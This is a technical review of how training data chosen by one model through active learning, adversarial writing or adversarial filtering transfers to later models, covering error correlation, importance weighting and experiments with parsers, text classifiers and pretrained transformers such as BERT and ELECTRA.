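# Model-specific overfitting in actively collected training data, and transfer to newer models

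## How a model can shape the data collected with it

Supervised machine learning fits a model to labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the answers people gave for them. Because labels cost money, research teams have long used a model to decide which examples are worth labelling. A team may rank unlabelled texts by how uncertain the model's predictions are, or have people try to write questions that the model answers wrongly. Either way, the model's outputs determine what enters the dataset. Model-specific overfitting here means that the resulting data helps the model used to collect it (the acquisition model) but does little for a different model trained on it later (a successor model).

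Two language tasks recur in the experiments. In natural language inference, a model is given a passage and a sentence called the hypothesis, and predicts whether the passage makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In reading comprehension, the model marks the part of a passage that answers a given question.

Many of the models are pretrained encoders, networks that developers first train on large amounts of raw text and then train further, or fine-tune, on labelled examples of one task. BERT (2018) is the oldest one relevant here. RoBERTa (2019) keeps BERT's design and improves the pretraining. ALBERT, released later that year, is a BERT variant whose layers share parameters. All are small by present standards.

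### Choosing which examples people label

In pool-based active learning, a team starts with a large pool of unlabelled texts and enough money to label some of them. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, set out the usual loop:

1. People label a small random part of the pool (2.5% in their experiments), and the team trains the acquisition model on it.
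2. The model gives every remaining text a score.
3. People label the highest-scoring texts.
4. The team adds these to the training set, retrains the model and returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The score usually measures uncertainty, and the method is then called uncertainty sampling. In its entropy version, the score of a text x is

H(x) = −Σ P(y | x) log P(y | x)

where the sum runs over the possible labels y, and P(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to label y. With two labels and natural logarithms, a text that the model rates 50/50 scores 0.69, and a text that it rates 90/10 scores 0.33. People therefore label the 50/50 text first.

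Every probability in the formula comes from the acquisition model. Another model would assign different probabilities to the same pool, so the annotators would receive different texts. The effect builds up over rounds because each round's choices depend on a model trained on the earlier choices. By the end, the labelled set no longer resembles the pool, which breaks the standard assumption that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Teams accept this skew because they hope the model will learn more from each label.

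### Writing and filtering examples against a model

Adversarial data collection needs no pool, because people write the examples themselves. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) presents a web platform for this work and describes the goal as an example that the target model gets wrong and another person gets right.

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical procedure. A writer received a passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis to fit the label, and immediately saw the model's prediction. The writer tried again if the model was right. When it was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third broke any tie. In one example, the passage said that melee weapons are used in hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The writer needed a contradiction, and wrote that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat. The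 model predicted "entailment". Two of the three checkers agreed with the writer, so the example stayed in the dataset.

The adversary is the model that people try to beat. It can stay fixed throughout (static collection), or the team can retrain it after every round on what people have written so far (dynamic collection). *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) compared the two.

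Adversarial filtering removes examples from a dataset that is already labeled. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) studied the AFLite algorithm. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on a small slice of the data and used it to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers. They then trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and tested each one on the part held out. An example's predictability score is the fraction of the classifiers tested on it that predicted its label correctly. They removed the highest-scoring examples and repeated the process. Using RoBERTa as the pretrained model, they cut a natural language inference dataset from 550,000 examples to 182,000. The remaining examples are those whose labels were hard to predict from RoBERTa's representations, so filtering with another encoder could have left a different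 set.

In the data discussed here, people write the adversarial examples, or a procedure selects them from an existing set. Elsewhere in machine learning, "adversarial example" usually means an input that an algorithm has altered, perhaps by a few pixels or characters, until the model's answer changes. Findings on whether such alterations carry over from one network to another therefore do not settle whether written or selected examples do.

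### Why the data might not outlast the model

Labelled data tends to stay in use longer than the model that helped to collect it, because labels are expensive and models improve quickly. Lowell and colleagues asked how useful an actively collected dataset is to the next model, and they are usually cited for the concern that it may be too specific to the first. Wallace and colleagues cite them when asking whether adversarially written data might also be too specific to the model it was written to fool.

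Choosing examples that the acquisition model does not yet handle skews the data, and the skew affects every model trained on it. A successor benefits from that choice only if it has similar gaps. If its gaps are different, it could plausibly perform worse than if it had trained on a random sample from the same pool.

Kiela and colleagues concede much of this. They answer the question of how to account for models that do not exist yet with "Obviously, we can't", but argue that present models, taken together, are probably close enough to the right decision boundaries for the data to stay useful. They admit that nothing guarantees this. They also suggest using several architectures as the adversary, each trained with several random seeds.

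How much a successor loses depends on what the examples exploit, and there are roughly three degrees of dependence.

Training the same network twice on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples, produces models with partly different errors. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) kept only reading-comprehension questions that their BERT model had failed, so that model scored 0% on them by construction. Ten retrained copies averaged about 19% exact matches with the reference answer. Changing the random seed therefore removed some of the difficulty, but most of it remained.

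**Dependence on a model family.** Some examples exploit weaknesses that models with the same architecture or pretraining share. In their later rounds, Nie and colleagues picked the adversary at random from several RoBERTa copies so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. The copies together still scored below chance on the resulting test questions, and Nie and colleagues concluded that the writers had found weaknesses of the model class. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found a related effect with filtering. The filtered test sets were much harder for models fine-tuned from the same pretrained base as the adversary.

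An example collected with one model may depend on a weakness that most models share. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) found that image-recognition networks make errors on largely the same pictures, whatever their architecture. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 language models from 21 providers on a mathematics benchmark, and all 67 failed the same 17 of 330 problems. Examples of this sort should stay useful through several generations of models, whereas examples that beat only one trained copy may stop being useful after the next training run.

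### Counting shared failures

One way to measure the overlap between two models' failures is to compare it with the overlap expected if their errors were independent. In a hypothetical case, models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions. A fails 200, B fails 150, and both fail 90. If their errors were independent, B would fail 15% of the questions that A failed, and the two would share 0.20 × 0.15 × 1,000 = 30 failures. B actually fails 45% of those questions (90 of 200), three times the expected rate.

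Error transfer occurs when two models get the same example wrong. Suppose model A scores 80% on 1,000 questions and model B scores 85%. A gets 200 questions wrong, and B gets 90 of those (45%) wrong too. The 45% means little unless it is compared with B's overall failure rate of 15%, because a weak model that fails 45% of all questions would show the same figure without sharing any of A's weaknesses. B answers the other 110 of A's failures correctly, so on a test set made only of A's failures, A would score 0% and B 55%.

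Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that separates the two sources of overlap. With error rates a and b and an error correlation ρ,

P(both fail) = ab + ρ √(a(1 − a)) √(b(1 − b))

The product ab is the overlap expected by chance. In the invented case, 0.09 = 0.03 + 0.143ρ, so ρ is about 0.42.

That value is realistic for current language models. On a mix of benchmarks, Chen measured an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers. At the error rates of A and B, B would then fail 53% or 48% of the questions that A failed. Gorbett and colleagues found lower correlations, 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, which would give 41% and 34%. Their setting was narrower, because they trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgements from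 the models' internal activations and counted only errors on false claims. In both studies, changing the provider or family removes a fairly small part of the overlap, and B would still fail the questions that A failed at more than twice its base rate.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models and found that those sharing a developer or architecture make more similar errors. Accurate models also made similar errors when they shared neither, which is relevant to successors because they are usually more accurate. The paper measured similarity by how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, which was 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% expected by chance. This does not measure how often B fails where A failed. A much stronger successor could share A's misconceptions on the questions it misses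 and still correctly answer most of the questions A failed.

### Why shared errors do not settle what a model can learn

Training transfer, which is separate, occurs when data collected with one model improves another model trained on it. Either kind of transfer can occur without much of the other, and Bartolo and colleagues found a case of each in their experiments. Besides BERT and RoBERTa, they used BiDAF, an older recurrent network without BERT-style pretraining.

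BiDAF also failed nearly all the questions written to beat BERT. It got 5.6% exact matches on them when trained on 10,000 ordinary questions, and 6.9% when trained on 10,000 questions written to beat BERT. The same change of training data raised BERT's score from 15.6% to 37.4%. BiDAF probably improved so little because it lacked the capacity to learn from these questions.

RoBERTa, by contrast, was trained on 10,000 ordinary questions and then correctly answered 37.7% of the questions that BiDAF had got wrong, which means that many of BiDAF's failures did not carry over. Training on questions written to beat BiDAF still raised RoBERTa's exact-match score from 11.0% to 29.0% on questions written to beat RoBERTa itself. A model can benefit from training on examples it already answers correctly, for instance when ordinary data lacks examples of that kind.

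Every good model will also "fail" mislabelled examples, and no model should learn from them. This is a risk with filtered data, because Phang and colleagues found that filtering tends to keep examples on which human annotators disagree, although disagreement does not always mean that the label is wrong.

### A fair comparison

Measuring training transfer requires holding the successor fixed and varying only the data. Lowell and colleagues trained the same successor on equal amounts of three kinds of data: a random sample, native data (collected with the successor's own kind of model) and foreign data (collected with another model). They tested it on the same held-out examples and averaged the results over ten runs.

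An evaluation of foreign data needs both random and native data as baselines. The random baseline shows whether using a model to collect the data helped even though a different model was trained on it, and the native baseline shows how much performance was lost by changing models. Without either baseline, a finding that a successor improved after training on foreign data may show only that more data helps. Adversarially written examples are not drawn from a pool, so the nearest thing to a random sample is a set that people write without a model in front of them. Equal amounts of data also require different budgets, since Wallace and colleagues put the cost of a dynamically collected example at about twice that of an ordinary one.

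One number can then summarise the result, the share of the gain kept:

share kept = (foreign − random) / (native − random)

where each term is the successor's score after training on that kind of data. If a successor scores 80% with random data, 84% with native data and 83% with foreign data, it keeps three quarters of the gain. Zero means that the foreign data was no better than a random sample, and a negative share means that it was worse, provided that native data gave a gain in the first place.

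The share of the native gain that transfers is unstable when that gain is close to zero, which happens often in active learning. On a set of film reviews, Lowell and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier, on 10% of the pool. It scored 65.3% with both random and native data, so the share is undefined, even though it scored 65.8% with data chosen by a convolutional network. The convolutional network scored 65.0% with random data, 65.5% with native data and 65.3% with data chosen by the support vector machine. Its share is therefore 60%, but it would have been 100% if the native score had been 0.2 points lower.

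## Active learning with early text models: data chosen by one, used by another

Some teams deliberately use one model to choose training data and another in the finished system. The acquisition model must be fast because annotators need the next text within seconds, while the final model can be slower and more accurate. Tomanek and Morik (2011), in *Inspecting Sample Reusability for Active Learning*, trace the practice to a 1994 text-classification experiment by Lewis and Catlett, who used logistic regression to pick examples for a decision tree and reported good results. Other teams change models without having planned to, when they improve their features or replace their learning algorithm after they have collected the labels. Experiments on small statistical models produced conflicting results on how much performance the successor loses.

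### Parsers and small classifiers

Baldridge and Osborne (2004), in *Active Learning and the Total Cost of Annotation*, studied parse selection, in which a model picks the right analysis of a sentence from all those that a hand-written grammar allows. Their data had 5,302 sentences about appointments and travel plans, with an average of 58 analyses each. The models differed mainly in the features they used to score a parse, and the best one combined three others by multiplying their probabilities.

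Instead of comparing accuracies at a fixed number of labels, Baldridge and Osborne fixed the accuracy and compared the cost of reaching it. Annotators found the right parse by marking properties of it as true or false, and a sentence cost the number of marks plus one. The combined model needed the following amounts of annotation to reach 73% accuracy:

| Source of the training data | Cost |
|---|---|
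| The combined model's own selections | 2,050 |
| Selections of one of its three component models | 2,430 |
| Random sample | 3,680 |
| Selections of a weak model with semantic features only | 3,700 |

Training the combined model on data it selected itself saved 1,630 units compared with random data. The model kept 77% of that saving when its component selected the data, and none of it when the weak model did.

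The result for an ordinary upgrade was in between. One of the stronger single models had all the weak model's features plus others, roughly as happens when a team keeps adding features to the same system. It reached 73% at a cost of 6,420 with the weak model's selections, compared with 4,160 with its own and 7,150 with random sentences, so it kept about a quarter of the saving its own selections gave over random ones.

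Reusing data selected by another model did the most harm when there were few labels. One successor needed 1,160 units of annotation effort to reach 65% accuracy with either random data or data it selected itself, but 2,650 with data selected by a perceptron (a simpler linear model) limited to semantic features. Part of the gap arose because uncertain sentences tend to be ambiguous and take more marks to annotate. When Baldridge and Osborne counted every sentence as equal effort, active learning generally beat random sampling even when the model changed. But data selected by the two models with only semantic features still did worse than random data until this successor reached 67% accuracy.

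Reusing one model's selections for another generally took less extra labelling effort when the two models ranked a sentence's parses more similarly. The rank correlation was 0.92 between the combined model and its component, and 0.65 between the perceptron and its successor. A team cannot measure this similarity for a model that does not exist yet. Baldridge and Osborne concluded that random sampling may well be best when the later model is unknown, especially if software does some of the labelling. When they hid the parses that the combined model rated below chance, the labelling effort it needed with random sentences fell from 3,680 to 2,430, the same as with its component's active selections.

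Tomanek and Morik tested a wider set of pairings and reached a more favourable conclusion. They tried four learning algorithms on five general classification datasets, and five algorithms on two corpora for named-entity recognition, the task of marking names (of people, companies or genes, for instance) in text. Their reusability score, calculated from the area under each learning curve, is the share of the gain kept minus one, so adding one to the score gives that share.

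On the general datasets, foreign data (data chosen by a different model) beat random data in 45 of 60 pairings, and eight of the 15 failures came from a single dataset. On the named-entity corpora, foreign data beat random data in 36 of 40 pairings. All four failures involved a naive Bayes successor on a corpus of gene names, while every successor on the other corpus kept at least 52% of the gain over random data. Foreign data also matched or beat data chosen by the successor itself in 14 of the 100 pairings, so a model's own uncertainty is not always the best guide to choosing its training data.

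Tomanek and Morik also tested whether a model's selections are more reusable by similar models, and found that they are not. On the five general datasets, the correlation between model similarity and reusability ranged from −0.47 to 0.07. Similarity is symmetric, but reuse often worked in only one direction. On one dataset, a decision tree trained on naive Bayes selections kept 148% of its gain, while the figure for naive Bayes trained on the tree's selections was −113%. These percentages may be so extreme because the native gain in the denominator was small, but the sign still differs between the two directions.

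The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Baldridge and Osborne compared closely related models, which used the same or nearly the same learning method with overlapping features, and measured agreement on answers. Tomanek and Morik compared different algorithms and measured agreement on which examples were uncertain. Relatedness could plausibly predict how well data can be reused among versions of one system, but be a poor predictor for a switch from, say, naive Bayes to a decision tree.

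### Correcting the selection with weights

If actively chosen data contains too many examples of some kinds, an obvious remedy is to count those examples for less during training. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, built an algorithm on this idea. Texts arrive one at a time. For each text x_t, the algorithm computes a probability p_t of asking for its label, which is higher when the candidate models that still fit the data disagree more about the text. It then tosses a coin with that probability. On heads, a person labels the text, and the text enters the training set with weight 1/p_t. After T texts, the estimated loss of any model h is

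L_T(h) = (1/T) Σ (Q_t / p_t) · loss(h(x_t), y_t)

where y_t is the label, and Q_t is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise. A text has probability p_t of entering the sum and counts 1/p_t times when it does. On average it therefore counts p_t × 1/p_t = 1 time, exactly as if people had labelled everything.

In an invented example, a stream contains 1,000 texts, 900 ordinary and 100 difficult. The algorithm selects each ordinary text for labelling with probability 0.1 and each difficult text with probability 0.8, so people label about 90 ordinary texts and 80 difficult ones. Difficult texts make up 10% of the stream but about 47% of the labelled set.

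Suppose a successor gets 5% of the ordinary texts and 40% of the difficult ones wrong. Its true error rate is (45 + 40) / 1,000 = 8.5%. On the labelled set it makes about 4.5 + 32 mistakes in 170 texts, an unweighted error rate of 21.5%. Weighting ordinary texts by 10 and difficult ones by 1.25 gives (4.5 × 10 + 32 × 1.25) / 1,000 = 8.5%, the true rate.

This calculation does not depend on which model chose the texts or which model is being tested. In *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010) presented this as an advantage over earlier methods, whose data a team could not freely reuse with another algorithm. They showed that the weighted estimate is unbiased even for types of model that the active learner never considered.

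The proof requires every text to have a selection probability above zero. Standard uncertainty sampling violates this condition because it takes the top-scoring texts and gives the rest no chance of selection. Suppose that 50 of the 900 ordinary texts are sarcastic and that the acquisition model misclassifies them with full confidence. Annotators will never label them, except for any in the random starting set. If the successor also misclassifies them, five percentage points of its error go undetected, and no choice of weights can correct the estimate.

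Small probabilities cause a different problem, because they make the estimate vary widely from one sample to the next. If the probability for ordinary texts in the same example is lowered from 0.1 to 0.01, people label about nine of them, each with a weight of 100. The successor still gets 45 ordinary texts wrong, but there is a 64% chance that none of those 45 is in the labelled set, and the estimated error rate is then near 4%. If exactly one of them is in the set, it adds ten percentage points and the estimate is about 14%. The true value is 8.5% in both cases. The estimate is right on average over many repetitions, but a team collects its data only once, so its estimate may be far from the true value.

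Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues bound the variance of a single text's contribution by 1/p, and the 2008 paper describes controlling this variance as the biggest challenge. Its general guarantee is loose. If no selection probability falls below 0.1, the algorithm may in the worst case need 200 times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning. In an experiment on images of handwritten 3s and 5s, however, the algorithm used less than a third of the labels and performed about as well as a learner trained on all of them. The final model was of the same kind as the models that guided the selection, so the experiment does not test whether a different kind of model could reuse the data.

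Van Tulder tested whether data selected by one model could be reused to train another, first in a 2012 thesis, *Sample reusability in importance-weighted active learning*, and later with Loog in *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022). On a mushroom dataset, the second model did much worse with data chosen by uncertainty sampling than with random data, probably because uncertainty sampling had ignored whole clusters of examples. Importance-weighted selection performed close to random sampling on that dataset, but worse than random sampling on some others. Dropping the weights there often improved the second model, which suggests that a few very large weights had made training unstable, though in other cases only the weighted version worked.

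Van Tulder and Loog also asked when reuse is certain to work, meaning that the successor does at least as well as with random data on every possible problem. They argue that the acquisition model must be able to represent every solution the successor can, and the successor must be able to represent the acquisition model's best solution. Labels are limited, so an active learner that can only draw straight boundaries uses them to find the best straight line. A successor that can draw curves must then choose among curves that differ in places where the learner collected almost no labels, and a random sample would have covered those places better.

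Two models that meet both conditions are nearly identical. An upgraded model is usually more flexible, which violates the requirement on the acquisition model. Successful reuse is therefore not guaranteed, but Tomanek and Morik's counts suggest that reuse usually does not fail on a typical dataset.

The weights are even less useful for neural networks. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton found that weights affect a standard network early in training, but the effect then fades. For most of the ratios they tried, up to 256 to 1, a network that trained long enough was indistinguishable from one trained without weights. This is probably because a large network can fit every training example, whatever the example's weight. Penalising large parameters restored some of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning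 on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated this kind of experiment on toy data and small images and reached the same conclusion.

Removing the bias may not be desirable. In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021), Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth derived corrective weights for pool-based active learning. These helped models such as linear regression, but for neural networks trained on little data, the uncorrected bias could improve accuracy on new examples by acting as a form of regularisation.

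### Three classifiers and four datasets

Lowell and colleagues brought neural text classifiers into the comparison. Their acquisition models took the top-scoring texts outright, so importance weights could not have corrected the resulting datasets. They used three classifiers:

- a support vector machine (SVM), which sees only how often each word occurs
- a convolutional network (CNN), which scans runs of three to five words
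- a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads the sentence word by word in both directions

Both networks started from pretrained vectors for individual words and learned everything else from the labelled examples.

The four datasets were sentences from film reviews (labelled positive or negative), sentences labelled subjective or objective, questions sorted into six topics (the TREC dataset) and customer product reviews (labelled positive or negative). Each dataset had between 3,775 and 10,662 examples. A fifth of them served as the test set and the rest as the pool.

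Besides uncertainty sampling, Lowell and colleagues tried two other ways of scoring texts. In query by committee, they trained ten copies of a model on resampled versions of the current training set and picked the texts on which the copies disagreed most. In Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), which works only with the two networks, they ran one network repeatedly with a different random set of units switched off each time and picked the texts on which its answers varied most.

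The study paired every acquisition model with every successor and compared scores when the training set had reached 10% and 20% of the pool. Native data beat random data in 39 of 64 comparisons (60.9%). Foreign data beat random data in 48 of 128 (37.5%) and tied in another five.

A single row of the results shows how two separate effects produce these numbers. At 20% of the film-review pool, with uncertainty sampling, the LSTM scored

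- 67.2% with a random sample
- 67.0% with its own selections
- 65.8% with the CNN's selections
- 65.1% with the SVM's selections.

Active learning did not help the LSTM here, since native data was 0.2 points worse than random data. Compared with native data, data chosen by the CNN was 1.2 points worse and data chosen by the SVM was 1.9 points worse. The change of model therefore accounts for only 1.9 of the 2.1 points between random data (67.2%) and SVM-chosen data (65.1%). The share of the gain kept is not meaningful in this row, because native data gave no gain.

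Averages over all four datasets and both training-set sizes are more informative. With uncertainty sampling, they come out as follows, in percentage points relative to random data:

| Successor | Native data | Foreign data | Foreign data beat random data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | +0.5 | −0.1 | 9 of 16 |
| CNN | +0.4 | 0.0 | 9 of 16 |
| LSTM | +0.1 | −0.7 | 2 of 16 |
| All three | +0.3 | −0.3 | 20 of 48 |

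The SVM and the CNN did about as well on data chosen by another model as on a random sample, so they only lost the benefit of active learning. The LSTM gained almost nothing from its own selections and did worse on data chosen by the other models than on a random sample, so it accounts for most of the harm. Lowell and colleagues' opening figure shows an LSTM on the subjectivity dataset, which is a fair example of the LSTM results but not of the SVM or CNN results.

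With uncertainty sampling, training a model on data selected by a different model (foreign data) gave lower scores than training it on data it had selected itself (native data) in 33 of 48 cases, and higher scores in 13. Scores averaged 0.6 points lower with foreign data, and this loss was about twice the gain from active learning.

### Where the losses came from

Under uncertainty sampling, the customer reviews account for about 70% of the total shortfall from using data chosen by a different model, and the LSTM's selections caused most of it. Across all three scoring methods, the SVM and the CNN did worse with the LSTM's selections than with random data in 11 of 12 comparisons. In the worst comparison, the CNN scored 65.2% with data chosen by a committee of LSTMs and 74.1% with a random sample. With half as much data from the same committee, it scored 63.8%, the same as a classifier that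 always answers with the more common label.

This looks more like poor selection than overfitting to the LSTM. Data overfitted to the LSTM should still have helped the LSTM itself, but on the customer reviews it never did better with its own selections than with a random sample. The starting set had only about 75 sentences, probably too few for an LSTM's uncertainty scores to mean much. On the same dataset, the SVM's selections transferred well to the CNN, beating random data in all four comparisons.

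The subjectivity dataset provides better evidence for the original worry, because active learning clearly worked there and most of the gain disappeared when the model changed. Native data beat random data in all 16 comparisons. With uncertainty sampling, the average gain was 0.7 points for native data and zero for foreign data. Query by committee did somewhat better, with successors keeping about 30% of a native gain of 0.8 points.

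Lowell and colleagues also checked whether training on foreign data changed how the networks represented sentences. For each test sentence, they ranked all the others by how close their representations were to its own. They then compared the rankings from two networks of the same kind, one trained on native data and the other on foreign data. The average rank correlations were between 0.96 and 0.997, and they concluded that the representations were not notably different.

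These correlations are somewhat reassuring, but they do not explain the losses in accuracy. On the film reviews, the LSTM's correlation was 0.961 whether the CNN or the SVM selected its training data, yet its accuracy at 20% of the pool dropped by 1.2 and 1.9 points respectively. A shift that matters only for sentences near the boundary between two labels may barely change the rankings over the whole test set. Lowell and colleagues did not report the correlation between two networks trained on different random samples, so it is hard to know whether 0.96 is high. The LSTM's correlations were lower than the CNN's on all four datasets, which is at least consistent with its larger losses.

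### The opposite result for named entities

In the same paper, Lowell and colleagues found that reuse worked well for taggers, models that label each word of a sentence. They used two taggers. One was a conditional random field (CRF), a statistical model that scores whole sequences of labels, here using features such as word endings and capital letters. The other combined an LSTM with a CNN. The datasets were CoNLL-2003, Reuters news labelled with four types of name, and the larger OntoNotes 5.0, which has 18 types and includes news, conversation and web text. They measured performance with F1, which balances missed names against wrongly marked ones.

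With uncertainty sampling and 20% of the OntoNotes pool, the CRF scored 77.6 when trained on random data, 79.1 on its own selections and 78.7 on the neural tagger's. With the neural tagger's selections, it therefore kept 73% of its gain over random data (1.1 of 1.5 points), compared with 94% at 10% of the pool. The neural tagger scored 84.6 with random data, 84.9 with its own selections and 85.2 with the CRF's.

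Across both datasets and all scoring methods, native data beat random data in all 16 comparisons, while foreign data beat it in 15 and tied in one. This agrees with Tomanek and Morik, who had found that reusing data chosen by another model was reliable for named entity recognition but less so for general classification.

Neither paper establishes why the tasks differ. A plausible explanation is that many sentences contain few or no names, so a tagger learns little from them. Almost any acquisition model would avoid such sentences, so its selections would help almost any successor. In sentiment classification, every sentence has a label worth learning, and the choice between two sentences may depend more on the particular model. Sentence length could also contribute, since a tagger learns more from 30 words than from ten, but it cannot fully explain the difference, because Tomanek and Morik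 measured their budget in words and found the same result.

### How much weight the classification result can bear

Most of the differences are small. The film-review test set has about 2,130 sentences, so the 0.2-point difference between random and native data for the LSTM amounts to about four sentences. The customer-review test set has 755, and a single accuracy measurement on it has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Averaging over ten runs and testing every model on the same sentences make the reported figures steadier than that. Even so, many of the wins and losses are by only a few tenths of a point, and the tallies give a 0.1-point win as much weight as a nine-point loss.

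Lowell and colleagues reported no significance tests on the tallies. If every comparison were a fair coin toss, 39 or more wins in 64 would occur about 5% of the time, and a record as lopsided as 48 wins and 75 losses about 1% of the time. But the comparisons are not independent. For example, the CNN's random-data score on TREC questions at 20% of the pool is the baseline for eight of them. Selected data won seven of those eight, but only one of the corresponding eight at 10% of the pool. If the baseline at 20% was low by chance, all seven wins are suspect. The uncertainty is therefore larger than the coin-toss figures suggest, and the gap between 60.9% and 37.5% is better evidence of which rate is higher than of how much higher it is.

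The results also depended on details unrelated to the choice of acquisition model. When Lowell and colleagues first ran their experiments, their results were very different from those of an earlier study with a similar design, and much of the difference came from using different pretrained word vectors. At least one scoring method beat randomly chosen data in 75% of the combinations of model, dataset and training-set size. But a team has to commit to one method in advance, and could not know which one would do better than random selection.

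These problems are evidence against the benefits of active learning as much as against its transfer. In text classification, the model that chose the data gains only 0.3 points on average, so a successor has little of that benefit to lose, and a team expecting so small a gain would have no strong reason to use active learning. When the later model is unknown, a random sample is therefore the safer choice, as Baldridge and Osborne had already recommended for parsing. For named entity recognition, the evidence favours active learning even if the model will change.

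The networks also had little training data, about 600 customer reviews or 1,700 film-review sentences at 20% of the pool. In *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification* (2019), Prabhu and colleagues used eight text datasets about a hundred times larger than those in earlier work. They reported that actively chosen subsets 5 to 40 times smaller than the full data could replace it when training large deep classifiers. Their result suggests that selections transfer better when the acquisition model has more data to learn from. However, this comparison is with the full dataset, and a random subset of the same size might also have done well.

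Lowell and colleagues tested models with no pretraining apart from the word vectors. An LSTM that must learn how sentences work from a few hundred examples depends heavily on which examples it gets, and its performance was hurt the most by training on data chosen by another model. A pretrained encoder has already learned most of how sentences work, and *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) found no significant risk in passing actively chosen data between such models.

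## Active learning with pretrained transformers

Lowell and colleagues did not test pretrained encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, which are transformers, the network design behind most language models since 2018. Two research groups tested whether such models can use each other's selections. Their conclusions seem to conflict, in large part because they used different baselines. One group compared another model's selections with the trained model's own selections, and reported a significant loss whenever a small acquisition model came from a different family. The other compared another model's selections with a random sample and found no significant risk.

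Both groups also used ELECTRA (2020), which has almost the same architecture and size as BERT but is pretrained differently. BERT is trained to predict hidden words, while ELECTRA is trained to classify every word in a text as either the original or a plausible replacement.

### Small models that choose data for larger ones

A small acquisition model shortens the annotators' wait between rounds. Tsvigun, Shelmanov and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning*, timed this on AG News, a set of 120,000 news articles on four topics. With ELECTRA as the acquisition model, a round took 13 to 21 minutes and the whole procedure took 4.2 hours, compared with 2.7 hours for the whole procedure with DistilBERT. DistilBERT has 67 million parameters and was trained to reproduce the output probabilities of BERT, which has 110 million. It performs about 3% worse than BERT.

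Besides AG News, they used film reviews from IMDb and the two named-entity datasets from Lowell and colleagues' study, CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes. In each simulated round, they added labels for another 1% of the texts, or 2% of the words in the named-entity datasets. For classification, they scored each text as one minus the probability of its most likely label. For tagging, they averaged log-probabilities over the words so that long sentences would not score highly just for being long.

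In every experiment where the distilled model came from a different family than the successor, the successor did significantly worse than with data it chose itself. The drop was especially clear when DistilBERT chose sentences for ELECTRA on CoNLL-2003 and when DistilRoBERTa chose articles for ELECTRA on AG News. But BERT did no worse when DistilBERT chose its data, and other models did similarly well when their own distilled versions chose the data.

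Full-size BERT and ELECTRA also lost performance on CoNLL-2003 when they trained on each other's selections, so the difference in size was not the main cause. Tsvigun and colleagues concluded that the two models cannot be used interchangeably. To explain this, they trained several models on 1% of AG News and compared their uncertainty about the other 99%. Each model's uncertainty estimates were most similar to those of its own teacher or distilled version, except DistilRoBERTa's, which were slightly more similar to DistilBERT's than to RoBERTa's.

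In an earlier experiment on CoNLL-2003, Shelmanov, Puzyrev and colleagues (2021), in *Active Learning for Sequence Tagging with Deep Pre-trained Models*, found that DistilBERT and ELECTRA gained much less from each other's selections than from their own, but still clearly more than from random data. However, Tsvigun and colleagues reported that one successor, a simple convolutional network without BERT-style pretraining, did worse when trained on articles chosen by DistilBERT than on a random sample.

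Active learning's gain over random sampling is also modest. In *ALToolbox* (Tsvigun, Sanochkin and colleagues, 2022), ELECTRA averaged an F1 of 90.75 on CoNLL-2003 with its own selections and 89.72 with random ones. On AG News, RoBERTa averaged 94.4% with its own selections and 92.6% with random ones. If a successor model trained on the same selections still beats random sampling, it has therefore lost less than about one point on CoNLL-2003 and two on AG News.

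A team that already knows its final model can avoid the mismatch and still save time by scoring fewer texts. Texts that a model classifies confidently in one round rarely become uncertain in the next, so in most rounds Tsvigun and colleagues rescored only the most uncertain tenth of the pool and a small sample of the rest. This cut ELECTRA's total time on AG News to 2.6 hours, slightly less than DistilBERT took when scoring the whole pool, with no loss of accuracy. The method does not help a team that will change models later.

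### Letting a model label the rest of the pool

For successors of a different kind, Tsvigun and colleagues proposed a remedy based on pseudo-labels, which are labels that a model assigns instead of a person. With BERT and DistilBERT, it works as follows:

1. DistilBERT chooses texts over several rounds, and people label them.
2. The team fine-tunes BERT on these labels. BERT can use them without loss because DistilBERT's uncertainty resembles its own.
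3. BERT labels every remaining text in the pool.
4. The team removes the pseudo-labels most likely to be wrong. The share it removes equals BERT's error rate on held-out examples, so if BERT scores 92%, it removes 8%.
5. The team trains the successor, which can be any model, on the human labels and the remaining pseudo-labels.

The successor now sees most of the pool, so it depends much less on which texts DistilBERT chose. On CoNLL-2003, ELECTRA did as well as it had with its own selections, and better than the BERT model that supplied the pseudo-labels. Tsvigun and colleagues plotted learning curves but did not tabulate how many points were recovered. The *ALToolbox* results suggest a limit. If ELECTRA gains about one point on average from selecting its own data, and keeps part of that gain with data selected by another model, the remedy recovered less than a point on average.

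On AG News, the results were usually similar to those with native data or slightly better. ELECTRA did better than with native data in the early rounds when RoBERTa supplied the pseudo-labels, because RoBERTa learns that dataset better from few labels. Without the step that removes doubtful labels, the remedy narrowed the gap for XLNet, another pretrained transformer, but did not close it.

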